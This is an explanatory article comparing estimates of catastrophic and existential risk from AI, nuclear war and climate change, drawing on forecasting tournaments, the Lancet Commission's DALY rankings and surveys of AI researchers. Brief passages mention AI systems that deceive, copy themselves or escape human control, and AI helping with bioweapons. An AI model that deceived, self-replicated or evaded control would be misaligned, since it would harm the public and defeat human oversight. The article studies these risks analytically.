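Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
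|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

When an outcome given a 9% chance happens, that alone is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because such outcomes should happen about one time in eleven. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, though they are not four independent tests. All four resulted from the same general improvement in language models, so a forecaster who underestimated that improvement would tend to get every question wrong.

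In climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was about 0.01 million tonnes. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture. Their better results on AI therefore do not seem to come simply from knowing more about technology.

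The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules. One predicted that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the rule that continued the trend. Extinction has no trend to continue, and the "no change" rule would give it a probability of zero.

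The organisers had hoped to learn whether people who forecast the near future accurately were more or less worried about the distant one. The correlations between short-range accuracy and forecasts of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Someone who predicts the price of hydrogen well may have no special insight into whether an AI would turn against people. The superforecasters' good records are therefore not a reason to prefer their low figures, but the result does not support the experts' high ones either.

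The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so their estimate of AI risk may also be too low. In the survey after the tournament, however, superforecasters' median for extinction was only 1% even when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. Evidence that AGI is coming should therefore not take them far beyond 1% unless they also change their minds about how dangerous it would be, which they might do if it came very early and left less time to make it safe. In 2023, Alexander adjusted the tournament estimates based on how much forecasts on the public prediction site Metaculus had risen since the tournament. This raised the superforecasters' figure for an AI catastrophe from about 2% to 5%, still less than half of the experts' 12%. Alexander doubted that these superforecasters would change their estimates much, because most participants had already expected AGI by 2100.

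The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists.

### Percentages, odds and the spread of answers

The institute also surveyed college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, and found that the way it asked for a probability could greatly change the answer. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a reader of the full report writes that the public gave much lower estimates of extinction risk when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, with some unlikely events for comparison, instead of percentages. The estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude, according to this reader, which would turn 1% into 1 in 100 million.

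The reader suspected that percentages anchor people to numbers between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. Another commenter thought the examples of rare events probably had more influence than the odds. The examples came with the odds, so the result does not show which mattered more, but it does show that most people have no settled estimate of the probability of extinction for a survey to measure.

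An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected this effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most experts had already thought about the topic and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader answered that the effect could be a thousand times smaller than in the public survey and still change the estimates a great deal. This is a fair objection, but the tournament's other answers are somewhat reassuring. Superforecasters gave a median of 0.0001%, or one in a million, for extinction by AI before 2030, so they were able to give very small numbers even when answering in percentages.

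The superforecasters and experts were also fairly consistent when the question took a different form. Williams describes another question that asked for the year in which humanity would die out, with an uncertainty range. The superforecasters' range implied a 5% chance of extinction before 2250, which fits well with their estimate of 1% by 2100. The experts' range implied a 5% chance before 2080, close to their 6% by 2100. The public's answers were much less consistent. The median respondent expected extinction in 2500 but only nine billion more births, which would take about 70 years at the present rate. These answers don't rule out a framing effect among the participants, but a millionfold effect seems unlikely.

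The medians also don't show how widely people within each group disagreed. Forecasts of extinction by AI differed by up to about 11 orders of magnitude within a single group, which is the gap between 10% and one in a trillion. Some answers were exactly zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an online analysis of the individual forecasts, leaves the zeros out of its averages because a single zero would make a geometric mean (the kind that multiplies the answers together) zero.

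Differences among the very lowest estimates matter less than their size suggests, because a forecaster who says one in a billion and one who says one in a trillion would both do nothing about the risk. The ratio between 0.38% and 10% is much smaller, but it could decide whether a government treats AI as a minor concern or an emergency. The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', but estimates varied far more than that within each group.

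The medians are steadier than this might suggest. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around the superforecasters' median was only about twice the lower end. But as a commenter explained below the announcement, such an interval measures how precisely the tournament estimated the median. It doesn't indicate how uncertain each forecaster was or whether the median is right.

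All this weakens some comparisons between threats more than others. A change of format that raised or lowered every estimate by the same factor would not change the ranking, and neither would a general tendency to worry. Both groups rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, even though their estimates were at very different levels. The superforecasters' ranking for catastrophe is less secure. They rated nuclear war as a more likely cause than AI by a factor of less than two, and Alexander's correction would reverse the order if it applied only to AI. Climate change cannot be placed in either ranking.

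Participants' priorities for spending did not simply follow their risk rankings. According to Hadshar, both groups would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, or of the time of 100 new researchers. But when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear war first in their final answers. They may have thought that AI was the smaller danger of the two but more neglected.

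## The 2026 Lancet Commission and other rankings of threats

The forecasters of 2022 gave no figure for deaths from climate change, so their answers can't be used to rank it against AI and war. In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, set up by the medical journal *The Lancet*, compared all three threats, and hundreds of others, by how much healthy life people could lose to each. Its 35 members work in fields such as public health, economics, security and technology. One co-chair, Christopher Murray, directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a University of Washington research centre that estimates how much illness and early death each disease causes worldwide. The other, Natalia Kanem, used to head the United Nations Population Fund.

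The commission measured every threat in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count the years of healthy life lost. A person who dies at 40 instead of 80 loses about 40 years, and someone who lives with a disabling illness loses part of each year. This makes it possible to compare a war with a chronic disease.

### How hundreds of threats became 17

The commission sorted its candidates, which included diseases, injuries and social conditions, into a pyramid with four levels. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100* quotes the commission's description. The top level, for threats that could lead to human extinction by 2100, contains only nuclear conflict, with the famine that would follow, and malicious use of AI. The second level contains fifteen "major catastrophic threats", including climate change, conventional war, natural pandemics,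 air pollution, obesity, smoking, income inequality and the collapse of international aid for health. The third contains 99 other diseases and risks, each expected to cause more than 500 million DALYs by 2100, and the bottom level contains everything else.

According to El Espectador's *De la obesidad a una guerra nuclear*, a threat reached the second level only if the commission expected it to cause more than a billion DALYs between 2025 and 2100 on present trends, and governments had a reasonable chance of reducing the loss. COVID-19 caused about 500 million DALYs, so a billion is roughly two such pandemics. That is a fairly low threshold for a 75-year period, since it is about 0.4% of the 246 billion DALYs the commission expects from all disease and injury in that time.

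"Catastrophic" therefore has an unusual meaning here. High blood pressure and smoking count because they harm a great many people for a long time, although neither could kill a tenth of humanity in a few years. Only threats at the top level resemble the catastrophes forecasters usually ask about.

The commission left out asteroid strikes and supervolcano eruptions, which could in theory cause extinction, because it considered them too unlikely before 2100. It also left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Dockrill (2026) explains in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that nobody has made such an organism and that the commission thought it too early to quantify the danger. Much the same is arguably true of an AI that kills everyone, but the commission at least had forecasts to use for AI.

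A pandemic engineered without AI has no obvious place among the 17 threats, since the second level covers only natural pandemics. This gap is surprising because Ord rated engineered pandemics more than thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

The AI category is broader than its name. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes a passage in which the commission includes loss of control over an artificial general intelligence, which could happen without anyone intending harm. The category also covers AI-designed bioweapons, autonomous nuclear weapons and ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks. The nuclear category includes the use of nuclear weapons by AI, so such a war could count under either category.

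### Health loss that policy could prevent

The commission's main measure is the "amenable" burden. For most threats, researchers modelled two futures they considered plausible, one optimistic and one pessimistic, and calculated how many more DALYs people would lose in the pessimistic one. For climate change, they compared warming of about 1.8°C with warming of 4.4°C and found a difference of 1.89 billion DALYs.

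A high score means that what governments do could greatly improve or worsen people's health. A deadly threat that nobody could influence would score zero. Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future* reports that Ibrahim Abubakar, one of the commissioners, said the aim was to show policymakers where they could do the most good.

The table gives the published figures for the three threats and some of the others. Most of the ranges come from an Italian blog post, beppegrillo.it's *Dall'obesità alla guerra nucleare*, which is a weaker source than the commission's own report. However, its central figures for the largest threats agree with those in other press coverage.

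| Threat | Level of the pyramid | Amenable DALYs, 2025–2100 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity, poor diet and inactivity | Second | 23.1 billion | 19.5–26.9 billion |
| Low educational attainment | Second | 16.1 billion | 12.2–22.8 billion |
| Income inequality | Second | 13.8 billion | 6.47–28.8 billion |
| Malicious use of AI | Top | 10.4 billion | 0–15.6 billion |
| Nuclear conflict with famine | Top | 9.35 billion | 0–24.5 billion |
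| Poor mental health | Second | 9.35 billion | 6.34–13 billion |
| Unhealthy ageing | Second | 8.26 billion | 6.38–10.6 billion |
| Climate change | Second | 1.89 billion | no figure |
| Conventional war | Second | no figure | no figure |

The Russian-language account *Ожирение, ядерная война и ИИ* (Mixnews, 2026) lists conventional war after unhealthy ageing. If the list is in descending order of burden, conventional war has an amenable burden below 8.26 billion DALYs.

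The central figures make the order look more certain than it is. The upper ends of the ranges for nuclear war and income inequality are both higher than the central figure for obesity. The figures also can't be added up, because the commission calculated each one separately. A person with obesity may also smoke and have high blood pressure, and Dockrill warns that a sum would count the same lost years several times.

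Famine would spread the loss from nuclear war well beyond the countries that fight it. Sub-Saharan Africa, which has no nuclear weapons, would bear about 2.97 billion of the 9.35 billion DALYs, nearly a third.

DALY totals can be misleading when a threat changes the number of people. El Espectador notes that part of the benefit of better schooling comes from lower birth rates. Fewer births mean fewer people who can fall ill, so total DALYs fall even if nobody becomes healthier. In the extreme case of extinction, a DALY count can include the years the victims would have lived, but not the loss of all later generations, which many philosophers consider the worst part.

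### Whether the figures include the odds

The figure of 9.35 billion DALYs for nuclear war could be the loss if such a war happened, or that loss multiplied by the chance of the war. For example, a war that would cause a loss of 200 billion DALYs and has a 5% chance of happening has an expected loss of 10 billion.

The press accounts don't give the commission's formula, but their wording suggests the second meaning. El Espectador describes obesity as having the largest *expected* avoidable burden. The Italian post says the figures for nuclear war and AI disasters can be lower than those for obesity or poor schooling because the probability of such disasters is low. That explanation would make little sense if the commission had assumed that the disasters happened.

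The size of the nuclear figure is stronger evidence. The same post reports that preventing nuclear war would avoid about 133 million deaths by 2100. That is less than 2% of the people now alive, far too few for a war with "extinction potential". The simulated war between India and Pakistan in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review could kill more than two billion. But 133 million is reasonable as an expected number of deaths, because a 7% chance of two billion deaths would give about that many, as would a 4% chance (the superforecasters' estimate for a nuclear catastrophe) of 3.3 billion.

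The 10.4 billion DALYs for AI are also far too low for an extinction that actually happens. The commission's nuclear figures work out at about 70 DALYs per death. At that rate, the deaths of all eight billion people would amount to about 560 billion DALYs, more than twice what the commission expects from all disease and injury up to 2100. The AI figure is just under 2% of those 560 billion.

So the commission almost certainly allowed for probability in both figures, which means that neither describes a future anyone should expect. The loss from nuclear war will be zero if there is no war, and could be many times 9.35 billion DALYs if there is a large one. The ranges for both threats start at zero, which fits this reading.

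### Why obesity comes first

Obesity, by contrast, already harms people in every country, so the commission doesn't have to reduce its estimate much for the chance that the harm never occurs. The estimate of 23.1 billion DALYs over 75 years averages about 308 million a year, which is roughly six-tenths of the total loss from COVID-19. Obesity ranks first in 154 of the 204 countries and territories studied.

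Obesity's higher central figure doesn't make it a greater threat to human survival than nuclear war. Humanity could lose 23 billion DALYs to obesity over the century and still become healthier on average. In the commission's baseline, life expectancy rises, though healthy life expectancy rises more slowly. A nuclear war could cause a comparable loss within a few years and also destroy the farms and hospitals that people would need to recover. The commission seems to accept this, since it puts nuclear war and AI at the top of the pyramid and gives them special attention despite their lower central figures.

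CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* quotes a Lancet editorial as saying that the goal is not to rank threats. Many headlines ranked them anyway. CNN also notes that the obesity figure draws on far more data than the figure for malicious use of AI, because no such use has yet done harm on a truly global scale.

Climate change is harder to rank. Its 1.89 billion DALYs are a twelfth of the figure for obesity and a fifth of the figure for nuclear war, but the comparison with nuclear war is uneven because the climate figure is calculated as if the bad future were certain. It is the difference between two amounts of warming, apparently with no reduction for how unlikely 4.4°C might be now that emissions are no longer following the worst of the standard scenarios. Accounting for that likelihood would probably make the figure even lower.

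However, the figure covers only the harm that the researchers could model. The commission warns that a threat with a low figure may still deserve priority because its worst outcomes are extreme or because some of the ways it does harm have not yet been estimated. The low figure is therefore good evidence that obesity does more measurable damage to health than warming, but weak evidence about the chance that warming leads to a catastrophe.

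### Old forecasts in a new report

The commission had no past event from which to estimate the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100, so it relied on estimates of 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces these numbers to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The commission's comparison therefore doesn't independently confirm the tournament's ranking of AI, and it uses estimates made before the release of ChatGPT.

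AI's place on the list depends heavily on which of the two groups of forecasters the commission uses. If extinction means a loss of about 560 billion DALYs, a 0.4% chance of it gives an expected loss of a little over 2 billion, only just above climate change. A 3% chance gives about 17 billion, which would put AI second on the list, behind obesity. These are rough sums that ignore AI disasters with survivors, but they show that AI could move most of the way up or down the list without any new evidence. The commission notes a "wide divergence" between forecasters.

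The age of the estimates also matters. If the commission's figure for AI rose by the same proportion as the superforecasters' figure did in Alexander's 2023 adjustment, it would be about 24 billion DALYs, slightly more than the figure for obesity. That may be too large a change, but the ranking is a poor basis for deciding that AI matters less than obesity if one plausible correction can reverse it.

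Anderson contrasts the commission's numbers with a September 2026 statement by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, over three times what the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave for the rest of the century. This is only one person's opinion, but Hubinger has seen the systems built since 2022, which the tournament's participants could not have seen.

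### Rankings by other means

Other organisations compare threats without DALYs or probabilities. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, published in December 2025, covers climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and asteroids. Each risk has a short overview and a specialist's essay, which explain how a disaster might unfold and what governments have failed to do about it.

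Two of the foundation's choices are almost the opposite of the Lancet Commission's. It includes asteroids among its five risks, although the commission dropped them as too unlikely, and it covers AI only as a tool of war, with no chapter on engineered diseases or on AI systems that escape human control. Climate change comes first, and the overview emphasizes tipping points, the thresholds beyond which an ice sheet, a forest or a coral reef changes abruptly and often irreversibly. Such damage may take centuries to occur, and a count of DALYs that stops in 2100 would include little of it.

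The choice of authors probably affected the emphasis. The two scientists who wrote the opening essay chair the Earth Commission, an international group that studies how much environmental change the planet can safely absorb, and another member wrote the essay on ecological collapse. According to the Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025), the foundation is a key supporter of the group and funds part of its work. A foundation that funded AI research instead would probably have commissioned different essays, though that doesn't make these ones wrong.

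The essays are most useful where they describe connections between threats. Wilfred Wan, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, discusses the Ukrainian drone attack of June 2025, which damaged more than 40 strategic bombers that were part of Russia's nuclear forces. Wan argues that the attack could have led to a much more dangerous response if Russia had seen it as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken those forces. The political scientist Denise Garcia describes how AI could make such a crisis worse. Military AI systems shorten the time for decisions, so leaders might feel forced to approve a strike before they understood what was happening. A single crisis could combine both dangers, which a table with separate rows for AI and nuclear war would not show. But neither essay offers a way to judge how likely such a crisis is.

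The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks risks using a survey of people from business, government, universities and other organisations, who rate how severe they expect each risk to be over the next two years and the next ten. The ranking measures perceived severity and does not estimate deaths, so its order can look odd beside a list of extinction risks. HIFA's *The Lancet Commission on rethinking misinformation, health, and human security* (2026) quotes a separate Lancet commission, which notes that the Forum and the United Nations have ranked misinformation as a greater short-term threat than extreme weather or armed conflict involving states. This ranking is less strange over two years, when people are sure to encounter false information but may well avoid a major war, but it has little bearing on which threat could kill a tenth of humanity by 2100.

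Polls of the general public are also hard to interpret because the answers can depend heavily on the form of the question, as they did in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of graduates. A poll that uses the same form of question for AI, climate change and war can still show which of them worries people most, but the results are much better evidence of public support for action than of the danger.

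The Doomsday Clock combines the threats from nuclear weapons, climate change and new technologies such as AI into one number. Each year, a panel of experts convened by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs, decides how close the world is to "midnight", meaning a global disaster caused by humans. In January 2026 the panel set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight. This number can't be converted into a probability, so halving it would not mean that the danger had doubled. It also doesn't rank the threats, since the same 85 seconds could reflect great fear of nuclear war and little concern about AI, or the other way round.

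## Surveys of AI specialists

Only about 30 AI specialists answered the tournament's questions on AI, too few to show what the wider profession thinks. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked far more researchers similar questions since 2016. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers to four questions about the worst outcomes.

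The first was a general question that nearly everyone answered. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three direct questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

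| Question | Respondents | Share who gave at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects | 2,704 | 38% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

The third row is higher than the second, which is inconsistent because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts had assigned them at random. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. The first row's mean is also surprisingly low. It was 9%, against 16.2% for the direct question without a deadline, even though the first row covers every extremely bad outcome and assumes that the machines arrive. Respondents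 had to split the probability between this outcome and four others, which may have lowered their answers.

Changing a question's wording can change the researchers' typical answer by a factor of about two, but individual researchers differ from each other by much more. On the question without a deadline, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, and the mean was three times the median.

Headlines in January 2024 reported the survey's result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. They omitted that the question also covered futures in which people survive under the permanent control of machines, which makes it closer to a question about existential catastrophe than one about extinction.

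Most of the researchers (68%) thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In another part of the survey, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

### The answers from December 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10%). After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. On the direct question without a deadline, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

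The doubling overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as slightly more than half of them say 10% or more. Across the three direct questions, the share saying 10% or more rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, a small shift toward more worry. Opinion also remained very divided. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives 1% as the 25th percentile of answers and 25% as the 75th.

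Forecasts of when AI will match people give another reason to treat these surveys with caution. The 2024 respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and every occupation by 2098. The two events are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks. AI Impacts found a similar gap in 2016, 2022 and 2023 and cannot fully explain it. If the wording of a question can shift researchers' forecasts about their own technology by 56 years, their forecasts about human extinction are unlikely to be more reliable.

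The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. Portfolio adds that the survey probably includes too few researchers from the companies with the most advanced systems, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to choose whom to survey. Some employees of those companies have publicly given much higher figures, but people who speak out may not be typical of their colleagues.

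A 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome would be an enormous danger, yet many researchers don't seem to treat it as their main worry. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 43% to 46% for scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. Different people were answering a different question, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that some respondents who write "10%" mean something like "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out".

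### The same question put to language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question about risk with no time limit, word for word. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers varied far less than the researchers'.

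This agreement is not 241 separate pieces of evidence, because developers train language models on large amounts of published text, which is likely to include the polls themselves. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk therefore thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Treating them as a new poll would largely count the human polls twice.

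This explanation accounts less easily for the rise in the typical answer from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to how capable a model is. More capable models may produce better-grounded estimates, or they may more faithfully reproduce the views of people who write a lot about AI risk, who tend to be worried. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether the answers stay the same.

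### Catastrophe as a million deaths

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) gives higher percentages than any of these surveys, but for much smaller disasters. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, using the Delphi technique, which Beard and colleagues had recommended. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030.

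The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments added no new safeguards. The chance was highest, at 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design or the ability to spread copies of themselves. With practical safeguards in place, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

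But "catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on the scale of a civilisation to something intangible, such as democracy. Forecasters usually set the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. An expert could give 21.5% and still think extinction almost impossible. The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.35% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. That figure is about sixty times lower, but the two groups could agree completely about the danger because they were estimating different outcomes.

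Saeri and colleagues point out other problems with the scale. Some experts may have thought mainly of financial losses, because these are easier to quantify than harm to democracy. The levels may not match across types of harm, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The percentages are averages of the panel's beliefs, and a small change in the definitions could move some risks above or below 10%.

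In the study, the experts' figures for 18 separate risks each reached a reference level of 10%, but NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports this as a single 10% chance that AI will cause catastrophic harm within five years. The categories overlap, so the 18 figures can't be added together. On the experts' figures, the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than 21.5%, the figure for the largest single risk.

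### Leaders in AI safety

People who work full-time on preventing AI disasters give much higher estimates of the risk than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Nine answered 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

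The respondents didn't all mean the same thing by disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose power, and thought this might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Two people with the same expectations could therefore have given quite different answers.

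Narrower questions avoid some of this trouble. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040, joining China and Russia. This would be far milder than humanity's permanent disempowerment, and AI need not be the cause, but people will be able to check in 2040 whether it happened.

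In an online discussion of the leaders' survey, one critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, and had then given them essays by prominent members of the same circle. One of the people behind the survey agreed that the guests were mostly from that circle, but thought that many had answered before reading the essays. The essays matter less than the choice of guests, because someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million is unlikely to become a leader in AI safety.

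### Statements by well-known individuals

The estimates that get the most attention come from a few famous people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists several. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner often called a godfather of AI, has said 10–20%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds AI models, has said about 20%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks disaster from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

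Hinton, Amodei and Musk seem to agree, and their estimates are within the range that AI researchers commonly give. But as is usual with p(doom) estimates, the outcome is vaguely defined and often has no date. LeCun's comparison also depends on the probability of a nuclear holocaust, which is disputed.

Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates these probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. NDTV reports that he also told the BBC that a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him. Such statements show that people who know the technology very well do not regard the danger as negligible, but they are not grounds for preferring 10% to 5% or 20%.

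The more extreme estimates differ in their conditions as well as their size. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who accepts the 70% but expects governments to step in could give a much lower overall estimate. For example, if Williams saw a 50% chance of effective regulation and almost no danger once it was in place, his overall estimate would be about 35%.

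News reports can also misstate the period an estimate covers. The text of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly reports that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers the next decade, but the summary at the top gives the period as "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

### Who enters the field and who answers

A survey can mislead if the people who answer it differ from the people it is supposed to describe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides a clear example. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The audience answered almost the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. Among the 89 people who replied both before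 and after the event, the median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%.

| Group | Outcome and deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Same | 10% | 18.3% |
| Language models | Same | 10% | 10.2% |
| Leaders in AI safety | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
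| Harvard audience before the talk | Same as researchers, if AI companies are largely left alone | about 50% | 50.5% |

Before Soares spoke, the Harvard audience's figure was already ten times the researchers' median from 2023. Part of the difference may come from the assumption that AI companies are largely left alone, and from two more years of progress in AI. People who attend a talk with that title are also likely to be more worried than most. Knowing the subject better did not explain the high figures, because people who had read a lot about AI risk started with much the same estimates as those who had read little.

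People who fear that AI could end humanity have a reason to work on AI safety, which raises the estimates of safety specialists. They may also avoid jobs that make AI more powerful, which would lower the estimates of ordinary AI researchers. Kestin and Soares mention this second effect as a possible reason why the researchers' figures are low. If both selection effects are present, the estimate of a typical well-informed person who doesn't work in the field might fall between those of the two groups, although nobody has measured where.

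The results also depend on who chose to reply. About 90% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, the 51% of respondents who gave such answers would represent only about 34% of the researchers invited, and the true median would be below 10%. If they were half as likely to reply, the share would be about 68%. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups of researchers they compared had responded at similar rates. Seniority also made little difference to the answers. These checks are useful, but they can't show what the people who didn't reply think about extinction.

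Other polls that Grace and colleagues cite suggest that the results depend a good deal on who is asked and how. In a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, the median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2% instead of 5%. In a 2022 survey in computational linguistics, 36% of respondents thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the more than 6,000 people in that survey's target group replied.

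Specialists' opinions still deserve some weight because they know the most about AI. A doctor's opinion doesn't become worthless just because people interested in disease are more likely to study medicine. The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament forecast progress in AI better than the superforecasters did, though both groups underestimated it. Researchers who work with these systems are also more likely to notice how they fail.

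However, doctors learn from patients who recover or die, and AI researchers have never seen an AI take control of the world. Grace and colleagues say their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that influence how AI develops. Whether AI causes extinction depends partly on such factors, including how governments react and how well people could survive an attack. Hanania objects that outsiders can usually trust specialists when they agree, but these specialists give answers from zero to near certainty. The surveys are good evidence that a large part of the profession takes the risk seriously, but they give little support to any particular percentage.

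The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 debate between sceptics and worried specialists instead chose participants for their views, so the gap between the two groups' estimates, 20% against 0.12%, does not show how common either opinion is. But neither loose definitions nor a low response rate can explain much of that gap. The two sides had heard each other's arguments and still weighed them very differently.

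## Arguments and incidents behind the AI estimates

The two sides in the 2024 debate disagreed about arguments, because no AI catastrophe has happened that they could count. Most of the arguments describe one of two routes to disaster. As Axios puts it, people might turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Grey and Segerie add a slower route, in which AI spreads through business and politics until people give up most of their power, even though no single system has misbehaved.

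### Deliberate misuse

Few people who would like to kill millions have the skills to do it. Grey and Segerie argue that if an AI system could supply the missing expertise, one determined person might do what now takes a team of specialists and a lot of money. Biological weapons cause the most concern because a contagious disease spreads by itself, so even a small group could do enormous damage.

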